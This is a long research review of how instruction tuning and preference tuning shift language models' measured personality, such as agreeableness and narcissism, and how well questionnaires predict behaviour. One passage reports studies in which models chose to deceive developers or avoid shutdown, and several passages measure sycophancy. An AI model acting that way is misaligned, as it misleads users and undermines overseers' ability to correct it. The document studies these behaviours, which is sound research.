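The changes that Lee and colleagues highlight for Tulu 2 come from only one of the three wordings. With that wording, SFT raised agreeableness by 22.9 points, lowered extraversion by 22.9 and lowered narcissism by 37.7, while DPO raised agreeableness by 0.6. When the scores are averaged over all three wordings, the SFT result is much the same, but DPO lowers agreeableness by 0.6, so its effect on agreeableness is too small to have a reliable direction.

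SFT has a large effect under every wording, but how to interpret it is less certain. Llama 2 7B scored 53.2 before SFT, so its answers showed little preference for or against agreeable suggestions. The model clearly favored them after SFT, but as with the base models' questionnaire scores, a weak result beforehand doesn't show that the tendency was absent.

Meta's chat version of the same base model has almost the same agreeableness as Tulu 2 (76.2), but it scores well above Tulu 2 on extraversion (47.2) and narcissism (19.4). Two post-training recipes can evidently produce similar agreeableness but different levels of the traits closest to dominance.

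### Narcissism as a stand-in for dominance

TRAIT has no dominance scale. Its closest scale is narcissism, which has four facets: dominance, grandiosity, entitlement and superiority. Lee and colleagues report only an overall narcissism score, so a fall of 37.7 points could mean that the model stopped recommending boasting and special treatment but still recommends taking charge just as often. A narcissism scale would also miss dominance that isn't narcissistic, such as calmly organizing a group.

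Extraversion has a similar problem. In one item, the narrator must choose between going to a fashionable show and working on a project due the next day. The extraverted options are to go, but GPT-4 recommended staying home to work. In another item, the narrator wants colleagues to recycle, and GPT-4 chose an informative email over an office-wide competition. Both answers lower the extraversion score, but they look more like caution than submissiveness. The fall in extraversion and narcissism after SFT is therefore compatible with a fall in dominance, but it isn't good evidence of one.

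### Does the training data explain the change?

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the balance of traits in the training data. To measure it, they trained a version of Mistral 7B to label any text with one of the eight traits and a high or low level. They then subtracted the percentage of low examples from the percentage of high ones. For the preference data, they calculated this difference separately for the preferred and the rejected answers and subtracted the second figure from the first:

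balance = (high − low among preferred answers) − (high − low among rejected answers)

On Tulu2Mix, the sign of the balance matched whether the score rose or fell after SFT for seven of the eight traits. Agreeableness, for example, had a balance of +0.80, and its score rose. On UltraFeedback, the balance was within 0.005 of zero for every trait, which is consistent with the small changes after DPO.

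The explanation fails only for narcissism, the trait most relevant to dominance. Tulu2Mix contains slightly more examples of high narcissism than of low (a balance of +0.09), yet the narcissism score fell by 37.7 points.

The sizes of the imbalances don't match the sizes of the score changes either. Openness had by far the largest imbalance, at −31, but its score fell by only 8.2 points, while Machiavellianism had a balance of −0.01 and fell by 35.4 points. The seven matching signs are also weaker evidence than they seem because the traits don't vary independently. When the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to take on different personalities, its scores for narcissism and Machiavellianism correlated at 0.97.

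In a wider comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 between the data balance and the change in scores. They left out openness as an outlier, and including it reduces the correlation to about 0.19.

The labels are another weak point. On 300 questionnaire items it had not seen, the labeling model got the level right 93 percent of the time but the trait only 64 percent of the time. It also has to assign a trait to the many texts in instruction data that have no obvious personality content.

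SFT may instead teach the model a role. Thousands of patient, helpful answers could lead it to recommend considerate behavior and reject manipulation, even if few of those answers are about kindness or narcissism. This would account for the fall in narcissism, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Whether the DPO result generalizes

DPO changed Zephyr's agreeableness and neuroticism more than SFT had. It lowered agreeableness under all three wordings, by 3 to 9 points, and raised neuroticism from 23.1 to 40.0. Zephyr's DPO training also used UltraFeedback, so a neutral balance in that dataset doesn't guarantee a neutral result. Results from one model family and one preference dataset therefore can't show that preference tuning has little effect on personality in general.

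Research on political and social values helps explain when preference tuning matters. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models and tracked the opinions the models expressed in answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38 in a Llama 3 model, mostly within the first tenth of training. DPO on UltraFeedback changed the probability of each stance by at most 0.13 on the three topics they report in detail.

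Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets, which usually express similar values and so provide little signal about values. When they built preference data in which the two answers deliberately expressed different values, preference tuning did change the model's values. The effect also depends on the tuning method. Training on UltraFeedback with SimPO, an alternative to DPO, raised support for climate action by 0.27.

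Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the data more tightly. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree and varied the share of training answers that matched each group, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. In one experiment, they first used SFT to give copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed the leaning, however strong it was. DPO on balanced data left each model close to where it started, and it corrected a strong leaning only when a clear majority of the answers came from the other side.

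A small change after DPO on balanced data is therefore expected, and it is weak evidence of what DPO would do with data that consistently favored deferential or assertive answers. Both studies measured opinions, so applying their results to agreeableness is an inference. Researchers could easily test it by building preference pairs that differ only in assertiveness and repeating the Tulu 2 comparison.

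DPO can also change how strongly a model responds to personas without changing its default score. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares persona effects before and after each training stage. In Olmo 3, the total change relative to the size of the effects before each stage was almost as large at DPO (0.868) as at SFT (0.892). Much of the DPO change was an overall increase in persona effects by a factor of 1.8. A test like TRAIT, which has no persona in the prompt, could easily miss such a change.

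### What a base model brings from pretraining

The base model, the starting point for the stage comparison, already has tendencies that depend on its training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

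The added text reduced harmful choices in scenarios where an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. The base model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model also trained on text about well-behaved AI.

When the prompt told the models they were AI systems, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI scored lower on TRAIT's Machiavellianism and psychopathy scales than the one trained on ordinary text. Differences on the Big Five, including agreeableness and extraversion, were minimal. The model trained on little text about AI stayed closest to random answers on the Big Five, and Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. This is another reason not to read a base model's score near 50 as moderate agreeableness.

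The researchers then gave all the models the same SFT and DPO. This removed most of the differences in Dark Triad scores, but not the difference in high-stakes choices. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI. Models with similar personality scores after post-training can therefore still behave differently because of their pretraining.

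Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such tendencies inside the network. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activity when writing text that shows a trait and when writing text that shows the opposite. Adding the vector to the model's activity as it writes strengthens the trait. The researchers described a character named Alex as, for example, cruel or kind and had the base model continue a sentence about what Alex would do.

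Researchers extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. The traits were evil, sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, although humor developed much later than evil. Post-training therefore did not have to create the vectors, and those from early checkpoints also worked on the finished assistant. They did continue to change, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions.

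Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared the stages of post-training, and their results only partly agree with those for Tulu 2. SFT weakened the effect of the impolite vector, while the evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only at DPO. These results measure how easily a vector can bring out a trait, not how often the assistant displays it unprompted, and none of the four traits is agreeableness or dominance. Impoliteness is probably the closest to low agreeableness, and the weakening of its vector at SFT fits the Tulu 2 result. Sycophancy overlaps with the compliant side of agreeableness, but its vector didn't weaken until DPO.

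## Six open models before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning raised agreeableness sharply in Tulu 2 but not in the Mistral family, so more pairs of base and instruction-tuned models are needed to see which result is typical. Han and colleagues tested six pairs from four model families, then checked whether the questionnaire scores predicted behavior. They presented the study, with the same abstract, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 and at ICML in 2026.

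The instruction-tuned models described themselves as more agreeable, more open and less neurotic than the base models did, but these descriptions predicted their behavior poorly. The evidence for the rise in agreeableness is weaker than the paper's summary implies. However, agreeableness predicted behavior better than the other traits did, at least in the larger models.

### Six pairs, two questionnaires

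The six pairs are Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion), Qwen2.5 in two sizes (1.5 billion and 7 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). All twelve models took the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals.

The researchers used three system prompts (opening instructions that set up a conversation). One was empty, and the others read "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". They combined each prompt with three settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and ran every combination three times, so each model answered each item 27 times.

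Both models in a pair received the same prompt, except that the base model's ended with "My rating is", and both answered by generating a number. This makes it much less likely that a difference in procedure caused the difference in scores. But the scale always ran from 1 for disagreement to 5 for agreement, so only the reverse-keyed items control for a preference for high numbers.

### What a coefficient of 0.74 means

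The obvious analysis would subtract each base model's score from its partner's. Han and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression that works in the opposite direction. It takes the trait scores from a run and estimates the probability p that the run came from an instruction-tuned model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 1.48 × openness − 1.20 × neuroticism + 0.74 × agreeableness + terms for the other three traits

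Each score is in standard deviations, and the regression also adjusts for the model, temperature and system prompt. Raising e to the power of a trait's coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change when that trait rises by one standard deviation and the other five stay the same.

| Trait | Coefficient | p | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | < .001 | 4.4 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | .003 | 0.30 |
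| Agreeableness | 0.74 | .041 | 2.1 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | .089 | 0.54 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | .739 | 0.89 |

If a run is equally likely to have come from either kind of model, an agreeableness score one standard deviation higher would change the odds to about 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient is 0.03 to 1.44, so the true factor multiplying the odds could be anywhere from 1.03, almost no difference, to 4.2.

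The paper treats the logistic coefficients as differences between the groups, which they don't measure. It puts instruction-tuned models about half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness, one and a half higher in openness and one lower in neuroticism. With a single normally distributed trait and two groups of equal size, a coefficient of 0.74 would correspond to a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation. With six overlapping traits in the same regression, the coefficient alone doesn't determine the gap.

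Because of this overlap, the null result for extraversion shows only that extraversion adds little once the other scores are known. Post-training may still have raised extraversion and openness together, in which case openness could account for the whole difference between the groups and leave extraversion with a coefficient near zero. The same caution applies to the negative coefficient for conscientiousness.

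Six pairs are also a small sample, however many runs each one provides. In a sign test, an increase in agreeableness would be significant at the 5 percent level only if it occurred in all six pairs. An increase in five of the six would give p = .22. Han and colleagues plot each model's profile but test only the pooled groups. The agreeableness result is the weakest of their three significant results, with p = .041.

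### Less variable answers, except on agreeableness

The researchers then used Levene's test to compare how much the scores of the base and instruction-tuned models varied. The instruction-tuned models' scores varied significantly less on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and self-regulation. Agreeableness was the only measure with no significant difference (p = .54).

The size of the reduction is unclear. The introduction gives 40.0 percent for the Big Five and 45.1 percent for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives a 60 to 66 percent reduction in median absolute deviation.

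Han and colleagues describe the change as a consolidation of personality. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models put most of their probability on one answer, as Binz and colleagues found, so repeated sampling produces the same rating more often. That would make answers to almost any questionnaire more repeatable, including one unrelated to personality. Neither this explanation nor Han and colleagues' paper accounts for why agreeableness was different.

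This result is compatible with the large rise in Cronbach's alpha for agreeableness that Serapio-García's team reported. Alpha in that study measured whether scores on different items rose and fell together as the character descriptions changed. Levene's test here compares the spread of scores without those descriptions, and a model can improve on one measure and not on the other.

The traits also became more closely related to self-regulation. In the instruction-tuned models, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell as neuroticism rose. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were significantly related to it. The coefficient for agreeableness was 6.60 in the base models and 11.36 in the tuned ones. Han and colleagues point out that the stronger pattern mostly resembles the human one. However, a general habit of describing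 oneself favorably would also produce this pattern, because favorable self-descriptions score high on all of these measures except neuroticism.

### Why the results differ from TRAIT's

TRAIT scores the advice a model prefers rather than its self-description, and it also showed higher agreeableness after post-training. The two studies have conflicting results for the other traits. The table compares TRAIT's scores for the two base models that appear in both studies with the pooled BFI result.

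| Trait | Llama 3 8B on TRAIT | Mistral 7B on TRAIT | BFI, six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71.5 → 76.6 | 73.8 → 72.4 | Higher |
| Openness | 74.9 → 57.7 | 70.6 → 49.3 | Higher |
| Extraversion | 48.4 → 34.6 | 41.3 → 31.7 | No significant effect |
| Neuroticism | 21.7 → 35.8 | 18.2 → 35.6 | Lower |

Lee and colleagues report detailed scores for five base models and their assistant versions. The assistant version scored lower on extraversion in all five pairs and higher on neuroticism in four. Openness fell in three pairs and rose in Gemma 2B and OLMo 7B.

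The choice of models probably explains only part of the disagreement. Both studies tested the Llama 3 8B pair, and its openness fell by 17 points on TRAIT. For model choice to explain the disagreement, this pair would also have to be an exception among the six on the BFI. Mistral is a weaker comparison because the studies used different versions of the assistant.

The disagreement over extraversion could come from a difference in statistical methods, since the BFI regression tests what extraversion adds to the other traits and TRAIT compares plain scores. That difference can't explain the disagreement over openness or neuroticism, because the average scores that Han and colleagues plot move in the same directions as their regression coefficients.

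That leaves the choice of test as the most likely cause. A BFI item on openness asks whether the respondent is original and comes up with new ideas. A TRAIT item asks how the narrator should spend time at a country fair, and the options include joining a craft workshop and visiting the food stalls that everyone recommends. An assistant can call itself original and still recommend the popular stalls, or deny being tense and still give a worried person cautious advice. Lee and colleagues gave the same models TRAIT and several self-assessment questionnaires, and the scores didn't match even when converted to a common scale.

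Agreeing with every item also gives an unusually high score on the BFI's openness scale. Eight of the scale's ten items are forward-keyed, so a respondent who answers 5 throughout scores 4.2, compared with 3.2 on agreeableness. But the same habit would raise neuroticism, which fell. A preference for flattering answers better fits both the rise in openness and the fall in neuroticism.

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models from 49 families on a Big Five inventory. Its comparisons of base and instruction-tuned versions suggested a similar shift toward socially desirable traits. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or above and behaved as a single trait, so a rise in one of them after post-training may be weak evidence of a change in that trait in particular.

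Self-descriptions and recommended actions match best on agreeableness, which makes a real shift in that trait more plausible. But the match is only moderate, since agreeableness on TRAIT fell slightly for Mistral, and kindness is the socially desirable answer in both formats.

### Five measures of behavior

In the behavioral half of the study, Han and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models: the six from the matched pairs and six larger ones (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o). Without base models, this half can test whether scores predict behavior, but not whether post-training changed the behavior.

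The models did four kinds of task, which produced five measures:

- **Risk-taking.** In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down. Good cards earn points, and a bad card loses points and ends the game. The model chooses how many to turn over.
- **Implicit bias.** The model assigns words such as "peace", "violence", "gentle" and "hostile" to one of two social groups, for example Black or White. The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias.
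- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. Half the questions include invented people or things. It then sees its answer and rates its confidence again. Overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, and inconsistency is the difference between the two ratings.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then gets the dilemma again with a user who favors the opposite answer, and the score is how often it switches.

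Han and colleagues expected, based on research on people, that more agreeable models would show less risk-taking, bias, overconfidence and inconsistency, but more sycophancy. None of the tasks lets the model take charge of anything, so the study has no behavioral test of dominance.

### How often the scores predicted behavior

For each model and task, the researchers tested whether trait scores were related to behavior across the model's runs. About 24 percent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

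If there were no relationship, only about 5 percent should be significant. The excess suggests some connection between answers and behavior, though runs of the same model aren't fully independent, which can also inflate the number. Even so, a connection that reverses direction about half the time isn't useful for prediction.

Most models were near chance, but Qwen3 235B did better. With twelve models and 95 percent intervals, however, there is about a one in four chance that luck alone would put at least one model clearly above 50 percent.

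Agreeableness had better results than the average across all traits. 62 percent of its associations were in the expected direction. About 27 percent were significant, which works out to 16 of the 60 associations across twelve models and five measures, and 12 of those 16 matched the human direction. For the other five traits combined, the share was slightly under half.

The pooled regressions show where the agreeableness result comes from. Each task's coefficients below are on its own scale, so they can only be compared within a row.

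| Measure | Expected sign | Six small models | Six large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | − | −0.13 | −2.15 (p < .10) |
| Implicit bias | − | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Overconfidence | − | 2.88 | −2.18 (p < .01) |
| Inconsistency | − | 1.18 | −7.62 (p < .001) |
| Sycophancy | + | −10.46 (p < .01) | 6.61 (p < .01) |

In the large models, agreeableness had the expected relationship with overconfidence, inconsistency and sycophancy, and perhaps with risk-taking. In the small models, its only significant relationship was with sycophancy, in the opposite direction from that in humans. The unremarkable coefficient of 0.91 for sycophancy across all twelve models combines strong, opposite results from the large and small models.

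The small models are the same six whose agreeableness rose with instruction tuning. In that group, higher agreeableness scores went with less sycophancy, so using the questionnaire to screen for sycophancy would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

Six large models from four developers are too few to show that agreeableness scores become valid as models get larger. But the result weakens the paper's general claim that even state-of-the-art models "fail to act in line with their reported traits".

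The design also makes a weak relationship likely within a single model. The questionnaire and the tasks were separate conversations, so the model could not see its ratings when it did the tasks. The regressions adjust for temperature and system prompt, which removes much of what the two conversations shared. The remaining variation is mostly random sampling, and there is no reason a model would turn over fewer cards because it happened to choose a 5 instead of a 4 on one item. Comparing different models avoids this problem but requires many more than twelve.

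### Giving the models an agreeable persona

To vary agreeableness directly rather than rely on chance variation between runs, Han and colleagues told the twelve models to be agreeable and repeated the questionnaires and the sycophancy task. They used three styles of instruction from earlier research, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", each with three sets of adjectives.

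Another logistic regression predicted whether a run had the agreeable persona or a default prompt. The coefficient for agreeableness self-reported on the questionnaire was 3.95 (p < .001), so each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds of the persona by about 52. Sycophancy, the model's tendency to give in to the user, did not significantly predict the persona. Its coefficient was 0.03 (p = .67), which multiplies the odds by 1.03.

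The detailed results are less uniform than these headline figures. Sycophancy coefficients ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three styles of instruction, and at least one was highly significant. The lay summary of the ICML version describes the effect of personas on behavior as "much weaker" than their effect on self-description, which fits the results better than saying they had no effect.

A second persona prompt described the model as disciplined and goal-oriented. It raised self-reported self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking. It also lowered self-reported agreeableness, although it contained nothing unfriendly.

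*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that a persona's agreeableness correlated positively and significantly with sycophancy in nine of thirteen models, with correlations as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B. Of the other four models, Qwen3 0.6B was always sycophantic, whatever the persona, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B Chat showed weak negative correlations, and GPT-OSS 20B showed a moderate negative correlation (−0.48).

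The studies made different comparisons, which may explain much of the conflict. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* relates sycophancy to how agreeable each persona is. Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with the ordinary assistant, which already describes itself as agreeable. If the ordinary assistant already gives in about as often as an agreeable character would, adding the persona changes little, while a disagreeable persona might change a lot. The studies also used different models and sycophancy tests. Together, they suggest that personas can change sycophancy in many models, but that making an assistant slightly more agreeable than usual may not change it.

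### Whether sycophancy is a fair test of agreeableness

The argument for using sycophancy is that compliance is a facet of agreeableness. In people, agreeableness is also associated with seeking harmony and going along with others' opinions. On this view, a model that rates itself as highly compliant should give way to a user more often.

But straightforwardness, also a facet of agreeableness, predicts the opposite response. A considerate friend may disagree because honesty is kinder than false agreement. Trust, altruism and tender-mindedness don't clearly predict either response. The total agreeableness score combines all these facets, so even an accurate score might be only weakly related to sycophancy. On the interpersonal circumplex, giving in to the user is mainly a form of submission, while kindness is mainly a form of warmth. The persona's adjectives, such as "compassionate", "supportive"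 and "empathetic", describe warmth far more than submission.

The task is also a flawed measure of giving in. The dilemmas have no objectively correct answer, so moving toward another person's view can be reasonable open-mindedness. The second prompt doesn't remind the model of its earlier answer, so it is a weak test of whether the model will abandon a position. The researchers also didn't repeat the question without the user's opinion. A model that answers a difficult dilemma inconsistently will sometimes switch by chance, and the score counts this as sycophancy.

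Restricting the reply to "yes" or "no" removes most of the ways an agreeable character could differ from a disagreeable one. Someone agreeable might acknowledge the user's concern, explain the disagreement gently and still keep the original answer. In this task, that reply would get the same score as a blunt contradiction.

The persona result is therefore good evidence that a higher agreeableness score need not mean a more sycophantic model. It is much weaker evidence that the score is unrelated to agreeable behavior in general, because the study did not measure whether the models became kinder or more helpful. The card task is even less closely related to the trait, and broad traits predict specific actions only weakly in people too, a problem the same group examined in a 2026 follow-up. A better test would include the base models and score warmth and yielding separately in full replies,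 using a repeated question to control for inconsistency.

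## Four model pairs whose questionnaires and generated text disagree

Han and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with behavioral tasks only in instruction-tuned models, so they couldn't show whether post-training brings a model's self-description closer to its behavior. A study of four matched pairs by Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) comes nearer to an answer. *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires* compared human questionnaires with a test built from real user queries. The revised version, cited earlier as *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, added an appendix on base models.

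Post-training raised the questionnaire scores for agreeableness and two related values in almost every comparison. The corresponding scores from generated text rose about as often as they fell, and the two methods agreed no better after post-training. The results for values are fairly informative, but those for the Big Five, including agreeableness, are too coarse to conclude much from.

### Scoring replies by their probability

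The text-based profile uses replies from *Value Portrait* by Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), who chose 104 queries from chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five short replies to each. About 46 people rated each reply for how similar it was to their own thoughts. The raters also filled in a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on ten values, including benevolence (care for people one is close to), universalism (concern for all people and nature) and power.

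A reply counts as expressing a trait if the people who identified with the reply also tended to score high on that trait, with a correlation of at least 0.30. A more direct method worked badly. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write replies that expressed a given value, only 9 of 80 correlated with that value in people.

In the first version of the study, Choi and colleagues asked models to rate how similar these replies were to their own thoughts, which is still a form of self-report. The revised version instead measures the probability the model assigns to each reply.

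Agreeableness illustrates how the questionnaire and generated-text methods differ. In the questionnaire, the model reads "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" and a numbered list of options from strong agreement to strong disagreement. For the matched pairs, the researchers record the probability the model assigns to each option number and average over both orders of the list. The base and instruction-tuned models get the same plain prompt.

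On the text side, the model reads a user's query, for example about which physical features people find attractive in women. One of the five replies discusses height and mentions that some people value tall women. It correlated with agreeableness at 0.337, so it counts toward that trait. The model never sees a scale or a question about itself. The researchers add up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens:

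log P(reply | query) = sum of log p(token | query and earlier tokens)

A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would score −0.7 − 1.6 − 2.3 = −4.6. Real replies have 25 to 50 words and score in the negative hundreds. The trait score is the average score of the tagged replies within each query, averaged across queries. For agreeableness, 53 queries have a tagged reply.

These scores have no natural zero and can't be compared between models, so the study compares the order of the traits. The table shows both profiles for the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B in the study's main analysis.

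| Trait | BFI-44 score | Rank | Text score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 4.72 | 1 | −284.9 | 3 |
| Openness | 4.35 | 2 | −285.5 | 4 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.33 | 3 | −291.8 | 5 |
| Extraversion | 3.25 | 4 | −270.9 | 1 |
| Neuroticism | 2.38 | 5 | −282.8 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, summarizes the agreement. For n traits,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

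The rank differences here are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 30 / 120 = −0.50. Gemma scores as agreeable and calm on the questionnaire, but it assigns the highest probability to the replies that extraverted and neurotic people identified with.

Across the eight instruction-tuned models in the main analysis, the BFI-44 correlated at 0.77 on average with its ten-item short form and at 0.26 with the text profile.

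### The four pairs

The table shows how questionnaire scores change from the base to the instruction-tuned model. The Agreeableness scores come from the BFI-44, and the scores for the two values come from the PVQ-40, a 40-item values questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 6.

| Matched pair | Agreeableness | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.24 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Gemma3-4B | +0.76 | +2.22 | +2.14 |
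| Gemma3-27B | +0.90 | +1.06 | +0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.34 | +1.05 | +1.06 |
| Mean | +0.56 | +1.08 | +0.98 |

Eleven of the twelve questionnaire scores rose, though benevolence in Qwen2.5-7B rose by only 0.003. The corresponding text scores rose in seven cases and fell in five, and their average change was zero.

The questionnaire and text results are not directly comparable, because the questionnaire changes are in raw points, while the text scores are standardized and show only whether a trait rose relative to the others. None of the PVQ-40 items is reverse-keyed, so a model that became more likely to rate any description as "like me" would also score higher on benevolence and universalism. The agreeableness scale has reverse-keyed items, which reduce this bias, so the rise in agreeableness in all four pairs is more trustworthy. It is also consistent with the higher self-reported agreeableness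 in Han and colleagues' six pairs.

The next table shows how well the questionnaire and text profiles agreed before and after post-training.

| Matched pair | ρ, ten values | ρ, five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| Gemma3-4B | −0.32 → 0.13 | 0.60 → 0.30 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.67 → 0.21 | 0.60 → −0.10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.62 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.318 → 0.339 | 0.525 → 0.275 |

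On values, agreement between the questionnaires and the generated text rose in two pairs and fell in two. The mean barely changed, although some pairs rose or fell by almost half a point. On traits, agreement fell in both Gemma pairs and stayed the same in both Qwen pairs. If post-training gave a model a personality that showed up equally in its self-description and its replies, agreement should have risen, but there is no sign of an overall rise.

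These results do not establish that post-training makes questionnaire and generated-text trait rankings diverge. Five traits can be ordered in 120 ways, and 21 of those orders correlate with any given order at 0.60 or more, so even the highest trait correlations in the table would not be unusual for random rankings. Swapping two neighboring traits changes ρ by 0.1. Four model pairs also provide little statistical power. Even if all four had moved in the same direction, a one-sided sign test would give p = .0625.

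Changing the procedure can also shift ρ by a full point, so ρ can't establish the apparent fall of 0.25. In the main analysis, instruction-tuned models wrote out their ratings and received prompts in their chat templates. The published scores from that analysis give ρ = −0.50 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with +0.50 for its instruction-tuned version in the matched-pair analysis.

### A shared change in the text

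Post-training did change the text profiles, and in similar ways across pairs. For each pair, Choi and colleagues standardized the ten value scores of both models and subtracted the base profile from the instruction-tuned one, which gave ten differences showing which values rose and which fell. They compared these differences across pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated changes and −1 for opposite ones.

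All six comparisons of the change in text between pairs were positive, from 0.61 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. Comparing the change in text with the change in the questionnaire within each pair gave 0.14, −0.09, −0.14 and −0.30. The text of Qwen and Gemma models therefore shifted in much the same direction, but the change in a model's own questionnaire results barely predicted that direction.

A model's questionnaire answers and generated text can disagree because nothing in training forces them to match. Post-training works mostly on replies to requests, while a rating of "has a forgiving nature" depends on a few option tokens after a question about the speaker. A model can learn that an assistant should describe itself as caring, and separately learn which advice to give about a marriage.

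The shared change may not be a change in values. Every model scored the same replies, all written by GPT-4o, so if post-training makes models prefer a certain length or tone, the same replies would score higher in every pair. If the replies tagged for one value happen to sound more like an assistant, that value's score would rise in all four pairs. The comparison also covers only the ten values, so it isn't evidence of a shared change in agreeableness.

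### Do the models recognize the test?

Choi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how easily models can tell what a questionnaire item measures. They showed models an item with the definition of a trait or value and asked whether the item measured it. The average F1 score was 0.85 for the BFI-44, 0.70 for the PVQ-40 and about 0.08 for the Value Portrait replies. The last score is ambiguous, because a model that finds no agreeableness in a remark about women's height may have missed a subtle cue, or the remark may not contain one.

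To test the explanation more directly, the researchers rewrote all 84 items of the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 as concrete behavior. "Has a forgiving nature" became "meets a friend for coffee a week after that friend let them down badly", and "has an assertive personality" became "says plainly at the table what they want and where they stand". They then calculated η², the share of the variation in a model's answers that comes from differences between traits rather than between items for the same trait. A high η² means the model gives similar answers to all the items for a trait.

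For the eight instruction-tuned models, rewording halved η² on the BFI-44, from 0.49 to 0.24. It also raised the trait correlation between the questionnaire and the text profile from 0.26 to 0.46. People would naturally lose some consistency too, since a forgiving person may dislike coffee or be busy that week. But noisier items alone would probably not improve agreement with a separate test.

The results from the matched pairs fit the explanation for values but not for traits. Post-training raised η² on the original PVQ-40 in every pair, by 0.196 on average, but left it nearly unchanged on the reworded items (−0.006), as would be expected if post-training taught models to recognize a value and answer accordingly. On the BFI-44, average η² barely changed with either wording, rising in some pairs and falling in others. Recognition may still contribute to the rise in agreeableness, but this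 experiment doesn't show it.

### Power, the value closest to dominance

Power is a closer match for dominance than extraversion is, because two of its three PVQ-40 items are about being in charge and making the decisions (the third is about wealth). On the questionnaire, power had the lowest or joint-lowest score of the ten values for seven of the eight instruction-tuned models. It was never last in the text profiles, ranking third for Qwen3-30B-A3B, fourth and fifth for the two Gemma models, and eighth for Qwen2.5-7B.

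A model whose questionnaire answers deny any wish to lead may therefore still readily generate text that power-minded people would endorse. But the tags make this hard to interpret as dominance. For example, one reply that correlated with power (0.37) advises a lonely person to get back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. Choi and colleagues report changes after post-training only for agreeableness, benevolence and universalism, so its effect on power remains open.

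### Validating the text profile

The loneliness reply had a correlation of −0.425 with agreeableness and +0.339 with neuroticism, so a model that assigns this kindly advice a high probability gains on neuroticism but not on agreeableness. Agreeable people may really find the advice unappealing, or the result may be due to chance. With 46 raters, about 2 percent of unrelated pairs would reach a correlation of 0.30. Because 520 replies were tested against five traits, chance could account for around 55 of the 228 trait tags. Each rater's agreeableness score also came from only two items. Neuroticism is measured even less reliably, since its text score rests on only five queries.

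Choi and colleagues looked for the same structure in people, using one half of the raters to tag the replies and the other half to test the tags. For values, human ratings showed more structure than chance (an η² of 0.084 against a reference of 0.023). For traits, the result was not significant (0.032 against 0.018). Since the test did not detect trait structure in people, failing to detect it in a language model gives no grounds for saying that the model lacks it.

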